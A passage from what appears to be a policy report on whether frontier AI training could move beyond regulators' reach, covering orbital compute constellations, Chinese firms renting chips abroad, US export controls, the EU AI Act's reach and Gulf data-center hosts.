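This calculation assumes unusually few tokens per training step. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16 million tokens per step, and at that size the cube's loss falls from 400 times to 25 times. But many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they do less computing for every byte they exchange. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 63 million tokens per step but uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which makes the loss about 115 times. Van Berkel may have overestimated the loss by several times, but the problem he describes is real.

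Faster links would help more. Google's designers envisage lasers that carry 10 terabits per second (Tb/s), a hundred times as much as Starlink's. The alternative is low-communication training, in which satellites exchange results only after many training steps. The table shows the results of applying both to van Berkel's original model.

| Laser link | Steps between exchanges | Slowdown in a cube | Slowdown in a sheet |
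|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 1 | 400 times | 1,800 times |
| 10 Tb/s | 1 | 4 times | 18 times |
| 100 Gb/s | 100 | 4 times | 18 times |
| 100 Gb/s | 500 | none | 4 times |
| 10 Tb/s | 100 | none | none |

Exchanging updates less often seems to reduce model quality only slightly in the experiments so far. In the DiLoCo paper, going from an exchange every 50 steps to one every 1,000 raised a small model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. In Google's later test with a 5-billion-parameter model, the loss of quality was negligible.

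But the lower rows of the table treat each of the 8,000 satellites as a separate worker, which creates a problem the table doesn't show. If the workers shared a million tokens per step, each would get 125, far too few for it to learn anything useful on its own. If each got a million, the constellation would use 8 billion tokens per step. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would then last 1,875 steps, and workers that compared results every 500 steps would do so only three times.

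A sensible operator would instead divide the constellation into groups, exchange results at every step within a group, and exchange them between groups only occasionally. Google's design of 81 satellites in a flat formation with a radius of 1 km suits this well, and about a hundred of these groups would make up van Berkel's constellation. With 10 Tb/s links and a million tokens per step, each group would spend 0.3 seconds computing and 0.5 seconds exchanging results. At two million tokens the two times would be about equal, and since they can overlap, little speed would be lost. With Starlink's 100 Gb/s links the exchange would take 53 seconds, so a large run would need much faster lasers even with low-communication training.

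Google has reached 1.6 Tb/s on a laboratory bench but has not shown that speed between satellites. Nobody has publicly trained a trillion-parameter model with a hundred separate workers.

Starmind's planned orbits make fast links even harder. SpaceX's letter to the FCC describes 4,999 satellites in each of the lower polar orbits, which would space them about 9 km apart, and 333 in each of the lower tilted orbits, which would space them about 130 km apart. A laser link's bandwidth falls with the square of the distance, so a link that carries 10 Tb/s at 300 metres would carry around 12 Gb/s at 9 km if nothing else changed. Larger telescopes and stronger lasers could recover part of that loss. As filed, though, Starmind looks suited to answering queries rather than training models.

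Smaller runs are much easier. Suppose that the 33 satellites from a single launch each act as a separate worker in training a model with 300 billion parameters. Each satellite needs about 37 seconds for a step of a million tokens, or about an hour for 100 steps. At 12 bytes per parameter, sending the whole model over a 100 Gb/s link takes about 5 minutes. Even if the satellites needed several such transfers after every 100 steps, they would spend most of their time computing. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet by 20 workers, which is not far from 33. Van Berkel's result is a serious obstacle to a gigawatt run, but it does not rule out a run at the EU's threshold.

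### What could be trained by 2030 and 2035

By 2030 SpaceX could plausibly have a few dozen computing satellites in orbit, more than two years ahead of its first deadline. They could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in two or three months if low-communication training works at that scale. The company would have little reason to do this except as a demonstration, since a gigawatt data center on land can do the same work in hours.

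A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take 36 successful launches of 100 tonnes each and 1,200 working satellites, with links that nobody has yet tested in space. Such a run is unlikely by 2030. No other company is likely to do it sooner, because none has a rocket of comparable size.

Starlink's growth is a useful guide to the scale possible by 2035. SpaceX began launching the satellites in quantity in 2019 and had just over 11,000 in space in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The same number of Starmind satellites would have about 1.3 GW of computing equipment. They could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 11 days at full speed, or in about six weeks with a fourfold slowdown.

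Training in orbit is possible by 2035 if Starship works and the lasers improve, but it would not be at the frontier, since the largest site on land should pass 2 GW in 2028. To meet its licence, SpaceX would need nine times as many satellites by the end of 2035 as it has managed with Starlink so far, and each weighs several times as much as most Starlink satellites. Amazon, a competitor, called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan." SpaceX will probably miss the deadline or ask the FCC to extend it.

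### Whose law applies in orbit

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, leaves no gap between states' jurisdictions like the one Del Complex imagined at sea. Article II forbids states to claim any part of outer space, but Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private companies do there and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party." Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space.

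A company also has less choice of registry than a shipowner. Only a launching state may register a satellite under the Registration Convention of 1975. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If several states qualify, they have to agree on which one will register it. The United States is a launching state for any satellite that SpaceX launches from Texas or Florida, even if a foreign customer owns it.

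Starmind is closely tied to the United States through its owner, launch sites, licence and much of its ground equipment. Moving to orbit would free SpaceX from local permits for power and land, but not from any existing law on frontier AI. State laws such as California's SB 53 apply whether or not the chips are on land, and the EU's rules would still apply if SpaceX sold the model in Europe.

But those laws don't cap training compute, and Article VI doesn't say how closely a state has to supervise. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, the FCC licenses radio links, and the Commerce Department licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. None of them has rules on training AI. Congress would have to pass a law to limit training in orbit, as it would to limit training on the ground.

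Such a cluster would be easy to detect, because radar and telescopes track satellites of this size and the launches are public. It would be harder than on land to establish what the chips are doing, because no inspector can visit. The treaty gives states a reciprocal right to visit each other's stations on the Moon, but there is no such right in orbit. A foreign government would have to rely on the United States, informants or intercepted data.

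If ordered to stop a training run, SpaceX could do so by sending a command. If it refused, a court could jail its executives or send marshals to its control rooms. Cutting the satellites off from the ground might not stop the run, since they could carry the 60 terabytes of training text on board. SpaceX estimates that its satellites below 600 km would take 1.2 to 1.9 years to fall out of orbit if they stopped manoeuvring, several times longer than a 100-day run. But the owner would need to communicate with the satellites to retrieve the model or sell access to it. Satellites that nobody controlled also could not be relied on to avoid collisions, and SpaceX's made about 40 manoeuvres each in 2025.

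Another country that objected to the run would have fewer options. It could ban the model from its market, withhold chip supplies or complain to Washington. It could also jam or attack the satellites, but this would be an attack on American property, and destroying them would scatter debris that endangered its own satellites. Its practical position would be much the same as with a data center in Texas, except that it could not cut the power.

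Supervision would be most effective before launch, when an inspector could examine the chips in the factory and install equipment to record large training jobs. Nobody could add that equipment by hand once the satellites were in orbit. A rule requiring these steps could be modeled on an existing FCC condition, which bars SpaceX from using the higher orbits until the company has filed a final debris plan.

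## AI companies that move to escape strict rules

An AI company can leave a country whose rules it dislikes by moving its headquarters, its staff, the legal entity that owns the model, or the chips to another country, without needing a ship or a satellite. Each move weakens a different basis for the first country's jurisdiction.

| What moves | Hook that weakens | Hooks that remain |
|---|---|---|
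| Headquarters | The company's nationality, if it also reincorporates abroad | Location of the chips, citizenship of founders and staff, sales, chip supply |
| Staff | The old country's power to question or arrest them | Their citizenship, the company's nationality, location of the chips, sales, chip supply |
| Legal entity that owns the model | Duties that fall only on the direct owner | Duties that fall on the parent company, and all the other hooks |
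| Chips | The old country's territory | The new host's territory, the company's nationality, sales, chip supply |

A company that moves its chips swaps one territorial regulator for another, so it gains only if the new host is more lenient. Moving the head office may achieve even less. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it uses, not by its location, so a company that moved from San Francisco to Austin and kept selling to Californians would probably still have to comply.

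### Chinese training in Southeast Asia

In the best-documented case, companies moved only the chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company, and ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. According to the version in The Irish Times, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), such training had increased since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. The Financial Times relied on two people with direct knowledge, and Reuters said in *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) that it could not immediately verify the report. Company records have since supported parts of the story.

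These companies were avoiding American limits on chips, not safety rules. Their headquarters stayed in China, so Beijing kept its authority over them. Chinese rules also forbade them to take private data out of the country, so they had to customise models for Chinese clients there. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, reportedly did all its training in China, where it had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the American bans.

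The ownership structure followed from American law. Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed this (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a non-Chinese owner.

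ByteDance planned to rent 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani then had only about $100 million in hardware, and it was unclear who was paying for the rest. Its investors include a Singapore venture capital firm, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Aolani says its customers don't own the chips or have any claim to them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

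Other deals were smaller. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions one by Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and one by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rented chips in Norway from the British company Nscale. The table counts each chip as 2.3 H100s, the ratio in American export rules, and assumes 40% utilisation.

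| Renter | Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, in Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 3.5 days | 6 months |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 | 8 days | 14 months |
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 | 8 weeks | 7.6 years |
| ByteDance, in Norway | 2,000 | 9 weeks | 8.7 years |

A two-month training run on INF Tech's cluster could exceed the EU's threshold, so Tan's view that the cluster is far too small to train new frontier models holds only for the largest runs. Tan does consider it large enough to fine-tune existing ones.

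Alibaba's arrangement was less visible to outsiders. According to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer of a company such as Megaspeed, which used that commitment to raise money for chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, then ran the chips at a data center in Johor owned by the conglomerate YTL, and Alibaba used them remotely. YTL denies helping to divert chips to Chinese customers and says its business is providing space, power and cooling.

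Records support the financial part of this account. Speedmatrix pledged equipment in June 2024 to Apex, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that internal Megaspeed records reviewed by Reuters show about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025. The deals include billions in refundable deposits involving Apex and agreements for computing capacity until 2028. The total includes linked transactions, so it probably overstates the money Megaspeed had to spend. But a customer that pays large deposits and holds the equipment as collateral has much of an owner's control.

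### How the United States and Malaysia responded

Renting chips looked lawful because American export law covered their shipment. The Commerce Department had long advised that selling computing capacity is not an export because nothing is shipped to the user. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of this business, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Instead, it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

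The interim rule of 16 November 2026 goes much further. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule also covers companies with Chinese parents, companies from about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes, and chips already installed abroad. Data centers that already serve such customers have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

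The Commerce Department also claims that some of the earlier rentals were already illegal. It says the 2023 rules required a licence to export chips to a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit their Chinese business to 49%, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Morales reports that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. If Spring used a similar share of the computing power at the Norwegian site, that rental could have breached the 2023 rules as the department now interprets them.

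Tencent's president told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas rentals could supply a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. American control over chips therefore still mattered after they had left the country. But the rule came a year after the practice became public, which was enough time to finish many large training runs.

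Malaysia had regulated the business lightly. It required no licence to import AI chips and did not make data centers disclose their customers, although people in the industry estimated that half of the country's 1.4 GW of data center capacity served the Chinese market. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips that leave the country. The rule was aimed at smuggling, and Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* noted that Chinese data centers could still import chips for use inside Malaysia.

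Malaysia prepared to advise data center operators not to do business with Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies after the United States blacklisted them in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that a data center bill should reach parliament in 2027, but that the trade ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers.

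Malaysia's second finance minister said "we will comply" with the American rules, in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Compliance could be expensive, because data centers and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, but losing access to American chips would probably have cost the country more. None of the Malaysian measures limits what anyone may train there.

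### Customer checks by cloud providers

The American rule depends on data centers knowing who their customers are. Heim and colleagues proposed similar checks in 2024, although they wanted them for AI safety as well. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it left office without completing the rule.

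Under the new rule, a chip seller must obtain records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data center refuses, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also applies when a customer trains or provides models on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by using an intermediary with no Chinese owners.

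Before the rule, Tan collected objections to such checks. Customers can hide behind shell companies or split a training run across several data centers. The Commerce Department already struggles to enforce its hardware controls, and providers that find the checks too expensive may switch to Chinese chips. Host countries may resent American supervision on their territory, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. American intelligence agencies might also lose a source of information on Chinese AI, since American cloud providers are technically able to monitor what their customers run.

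Splitting a run across data centers is the most serious problem for anyone trying to limit training. An operator would need about 190 sites to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days while staying below the American limit at each one. The rule counts linked data centers together, but someone has to discover the link. A smaller run, or one that exceeded the limit at a few careless providers, would be easier to hide.

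Some data center operators also know little about their users. Co-location companies rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, and YTL says the rule does not affect its co-location business. Another gap is the exception for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media. The chips that train these systems can also train language models, and a provider would have to tell the two uses apart.

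The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law by November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department can impose all parts of the rule without the bill.

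The rule also does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Tan expected that blocking only rentals in foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. This might be an improvement for a regulator worried about dangerous training, since American authorities could search the building and cut the power.

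The rule's main weakness as a safety measure is that it depends on the customer's nationality. An American developer that rented 100,000 chips in Johor to avoid a training limit at home would pass the check. A safety rule would have to cover every customer above a certain size, but it could use much of the same paperwork.

### Relocation over safety laws

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its training to avoid an AI safety law. Existing laws don't cap compute, so developers have had little to avoid by moving.

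In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then a draft. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so its warning was never tested. Companies have a reason to exaggerate such risks while lawmakers are still deciding.

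Manus, a start-up founded in China that sells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal in January 2026, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo it. Manus relied largely on other developers' models and did not move to escape a safety law. Its case matters because Beijing still claimed authority over the company after the move, and founders with family or colleagues in China could not easily ignore that claim.

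### Selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a company that trained its model in Johor would have the same duties as one that trained in Paris. Before entering that market, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

The main gap in the EU AI Act is models that a company keeps in-house. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, narrow this gap by covering models that a company builds into its own products. They exempt purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a model only for research loses no European revenue by staying outside the Act.

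A company can also leave Europe out of a release, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its new image-handling Llama models from European users, citing unpredictable regulation there. This protects Europeans from some uses of the model, but the company has still trained it, and people elsewhere can use or steal it.

### What leaving would cost

Suppose an AI company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and makes 20% of its sales in the EU. It keeps half of that EU revenue after the cost of serving those customers. Suppose also that complying with the AI Act takes 200 people who cost €500,000 each. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. For the table, suppose that the company would have to pay it every year.

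| Choice | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 200 × €500,000 | €0.1 billion |
| Sell in the EU, break the rules and pay the maximum fine | 3% × €40 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Stop selling in the EU | 20% × €40 billion × 50% | €4 billion |

Complying is by far the cheapest choice. Paying the fine also looks better than leaving, but the Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, and it would then lose the market anyway. At the same margin, leaving costs less than paying the maximum fine every year only if the EU provides under 6% of the company's turnover.

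The result can differ for a company with large businesses outside AI, because the fine is a share of total turnover. Alibaba's revenue was about $41 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $164 billion a year at that rate, so its maximum fine would be about $4.9 billion. Its AI and cloud business earned about $9 billion in the quarter, and much of its AI revenue came from China. If it expected to break the rules and pay the maximum, Alibaba would probably do better to stop offering its models in Europe. A start-up with no revenue faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which is small compared with the $5.5 billion cost of a cluster for the largest published run.

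A 1 GW site costs about $21 million a day even when idle, so moving its chips would cost about $1.9 billion if it took three months, not counting transport or new buildings. That would pay for well over a decade of compliance in this example. Building a new site abroad takes at least a year, and some engineers would refuse to move. Renting is faster, as the Chinese companies found, but it depends on spare capacity abroad and on permission from the country that controls the chips.

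Suppose a cap on training would cost the company a tenth of its worldwide sales, because rivals elsewhere could train better models. At a 50% margin, that is €2 billion a year in lost profit. If the cap applied only to training on the country's territory, moving the chips could pay for itself in about a year. If the EU instead applied the cap to every model sold in Europe, moving the chips would not help, and leaving the market would cost €4 billion a year in profit. The company would then do better to accept the cap, unless it expected the cap to reduce its worldwide sales by more than a fifth.

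## States that openly host clusters under loose rules

An AI company that moves its chips to avoid a cap on training needs a host country that has no cap. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the most likely candidates. Both are building large clusters with American partners, and neither seems to have a law that limits or checks the training of frontier models. Malaysia, where Chinese companies rented chips, is similarly permissive, but in the Gulf the state backs the main builders.

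### Why a state would host without checking

Gulf governments want industries that will outlast oil, and their investment funds can pay for them. In late 2024, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described American AI companies turning to the region for money and for power plants they couldn't get quickly at home.

Electricity is only about 7% of the annual cost of a 1 GW site, so getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. American developers can wait years for a grid connection, whereas state-backed companies in the UAE plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), this coordination is the advantage competitors will find hardest to copy. The UAE is building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas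 plant specifically for data centers.

Hosting also brings influence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that American companies could come to depend on sites abroad. Moving out would be expensive, so the host could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. The UAE also wants its own models. Its AI minister pointed to two Emirati models, Jais and K2 Think, and offered to help other countries that can't build theirs (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, 2026).

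All of these are reasons for a host not to look too closely at what its tenants train. A host that demanded to see a tenant's code, or halted a training run, would give the tenant a reason to move to a neighboring rival. It would also have to explain why its own developers were exempt. The host collects rent whether or not a model is dangerous, while much of the damage from a dangerous one might fall on other countries.

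### Announced and running capacity

The UAE's main project is a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW, announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The builder is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. Work has begun only on the first phase, Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost about $30 billion. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and the May 2025 announcement named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators.

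The first 200 MW were due in 2026. In February, G42's chief executive claimed that by summer the country would be able to add 200 to 500 MW every quarter (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*). In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived (Khaleej Times, 2026, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*). In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed. For comparison, all the data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 MW.

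The other 4 GW are still only planned, and the plan is changing. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the government will probably replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Saudi Arabia is building data centers through Humain, a company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. The fund now owns 51% of Humain and the oil company Aramco owns 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain plans to have about 3 GW of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. It has raised its 2027 target to 1.7 GW, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

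Humain already runs a cluster of AMD chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026), and a cloud service on Nvidia chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. In October 2026 it agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 MW of computing equipment, about 27,000 chips. That is only 5% of its target for 2027, though Humain also buys from other suppliers. The first 14 MW were due to start arriving by the end of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 MW are for an American client whom the companies haven't named, so outsiders can't tell who will use those chips.

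Two other Saudi sites are further from opening. At Oxagon, on the Red Sea, Humain and a partner are building the first 100 MW of a larger campus. The cloud company Nebius has provisionally agreed to rent up to half of it. EnterpriseAM expects this capacity to come into use from the end of 2027, while CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028. In November 2025, Humain also announced a 500 MW data center for xAI.

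The table shows what these clusters could do if every chip worked on one training run, assuming 40% utilisation and 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The third row counts each approved chip as 2.5 H100s.

| Cluster | Status in late 2026 | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, first 14 MW of the October order | Due from the end of 2026 | 3 weeks | 2.8 years |
| Humain, 50 MW for an American client | Planned for mid-2027 | 6 days | 10 months |
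| 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, the US allowance for each company in 2025 | Approved | 3 days | 5–6 months |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Under construction | 35 hours | 10 weeks |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | Under construction | 7 hours | 2 weeks |
| Full UAE plan, 5 GW | On paper | 83 minutes | 3 days |

The hosts mainly advertise capacity for running finished models. G42 says it can reach four billion people within a tenth of a second, which matters for answering queries but not for training. But the same chips can also train models, and even the first 14 MW of Humain's October order could train one past the EU's training-compute threshold in three weeks.

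### What Washington asks in return

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. The companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department promised to monitor compliance, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). The detailed terms are secret. Earlier negotiations dealt partly with the risk that the technology would end up in China, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. G42 had already promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had promised not to buy its equipment.

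Washington has since dropped the limit on quantity for the UAE. A July 2026 rule lets the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its cloud division Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists eight American companies that are also exempt, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status.

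Export lawyers told reporters they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. Either would give the United States more legal power over whatever G42 runs in Abu Dhabi.

The interim rule of November 2026, which limits how much computing power foreign data centers may sell to Chinese companies, also applies to G42. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rule leaves the UAE's exemption in place, and the Commerce Department will presume that it should grant licences to other buyers there. G42 can therefore import as many chips as it can pay for, as long as it observes the limit on Chinese customers and the general bans on weapons-related and certain military uses.

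None of the published conditions limits the size of a training run or requires anyone to test a model for safety or report that a run has begun. The secret terms could include such rules, but there is no sign that they do. The restrictions on training depend on who the model is for, above all whether it is for Chinese companies, and on whether it has a military or weapons purpose.

The November rule also repealed the American export control that came closest to covering the models themselves. The Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some that companies trained abroad on American chips. This would have restricted where the finished weights could go, but not the training itself. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the weight control is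 now gone.

### Foreign law on Saudi soil

Saudi Arabia has proposed to go further than leaving its tenants alone. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which a data center in the kingdom could operate under another state's law. The idea resembles a "data embassy", such as the one in Luxembourg where Estonia keeps backups of government records. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

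- A private hub serves a single foreign government, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub belongs to a company that serves other customers, again under the law of a foreign state that has made a treaty with the kingdom.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia holds a customer's content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved. That state's courts can issue orders about the content, and Saudi courts help to carry them out.

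The draft is mainly about who may demand access to data, but it would also affect oversight of training. If an American company trained a model in an extended hub under American law, and Congress then passed a limit on training, an American order to stop the run would have a clear legal basis at the site, which such orders normally lack abroad. If Saudi Arabia helped enforce the order, oversight could be better than it is today.

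The outcome would be worse if the chosen state had no rules on training or no inspectors to send. Saudi officials would have given up part of their authority over the site, and no other government would be exercising it. The site would be like a ship registered in a country with lax rules, except that Saudi Arabia would decide which foreign laws to admit and could still cut the power. A third country that objected to a training run would have to persuade two governments instead of one.

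The UAE describes itself in similar terms. Saseendran reports that its deputy prime minister compared the country's treatment of foreign data to its treatment of embassies, though he was speaking of trust, not of a specific law.

### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Foreign companies often run the data centers in a host country, so the host's own law is only part of what matters. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often this happens. During 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and then ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only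 supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, because they run the expensive ones. From this, Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They take 54% as the share on American soil and add 48% of the rest:

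0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

With the 56% for AI projects, the result is about 80%.

These figures are rough, since the calculation uses money to measure computing power and counts planned buildings as well as finished ones. The 54% comes from a survey of only the largest cloud companies' data centers. The first result would rise from 76% to 93% if all the projects with unknown operators were American, but the true share could also be below 76% because Chinese projects are under-reported. The study's figure of about 53% for the investment operated by foreign companies is slightly too high because most of the Chinese share is inside China; its table supports about 49%.

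Richardson and colleagues describe a legal basis for the United States to claim control of three-quarters of the world's compute, not control it already has. Such a claim would probably need negotiation with the host state and would succeed only if the company cooperated. Their search ended before the Gulf agreements of 2025. G42 and Humain would count as domestic operators, so American authority through the operator is weakest where a Gulf company runs a large cluster itself.

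Every AI project in the study whose chips were known used processors designed in the United States. Reliance on American-designed chips is broader than reliance on American operators, and extends to G42 and Humain.

### Stopping a run in Abu Dhabi

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take two weeks at the completed Stargate UAE. If Congress banned runs of that size or larger and someone began this one anyway, blocking new chips would not stop it. Withdrawing American technicians and spare parts would not stop it either, because at the pessimistic failure rate used earlier, the cluster would lose less than 5% of its servers before the run ended.

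An order to the operator could stop a training run within hours. If OpenAI or Oracle were running it, their executives would be subject to American courts. If G42 were running it for itself, the United States would have to ask the UAE's government to intervene. The UAE could cut the power the same day, and would have a strong reason to agree because its whole AI programme depends on American chips. G42's exemption also comes up for renewal in April 2027, when the United States could add conditions without a new law. Malaysia's promise to comply with the November rule suggests that such pressure works.

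The Gulf states are therefore within reach of regulation. But a government that could stop a training run is regulating it only if it also has a rule and a way to detect violations, and the United States has neither for training outside China's orbit.

Using the leverage would also have drawbacks for the United States. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there and hosts American troops, and in the July rule the US government praised its role in the war against Iran. American AI companies are tenants at the site, and the Justice Department's defence of xAI's turbines shows how a government can come to protect a cluster it relies on. Because the leverage belongs to Washington, a European government that feared a training run in Abu Dhabi would probably have to ask the Americans to help stop it, though it could close its own market to the finished model.

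### Chinese chips as a second source

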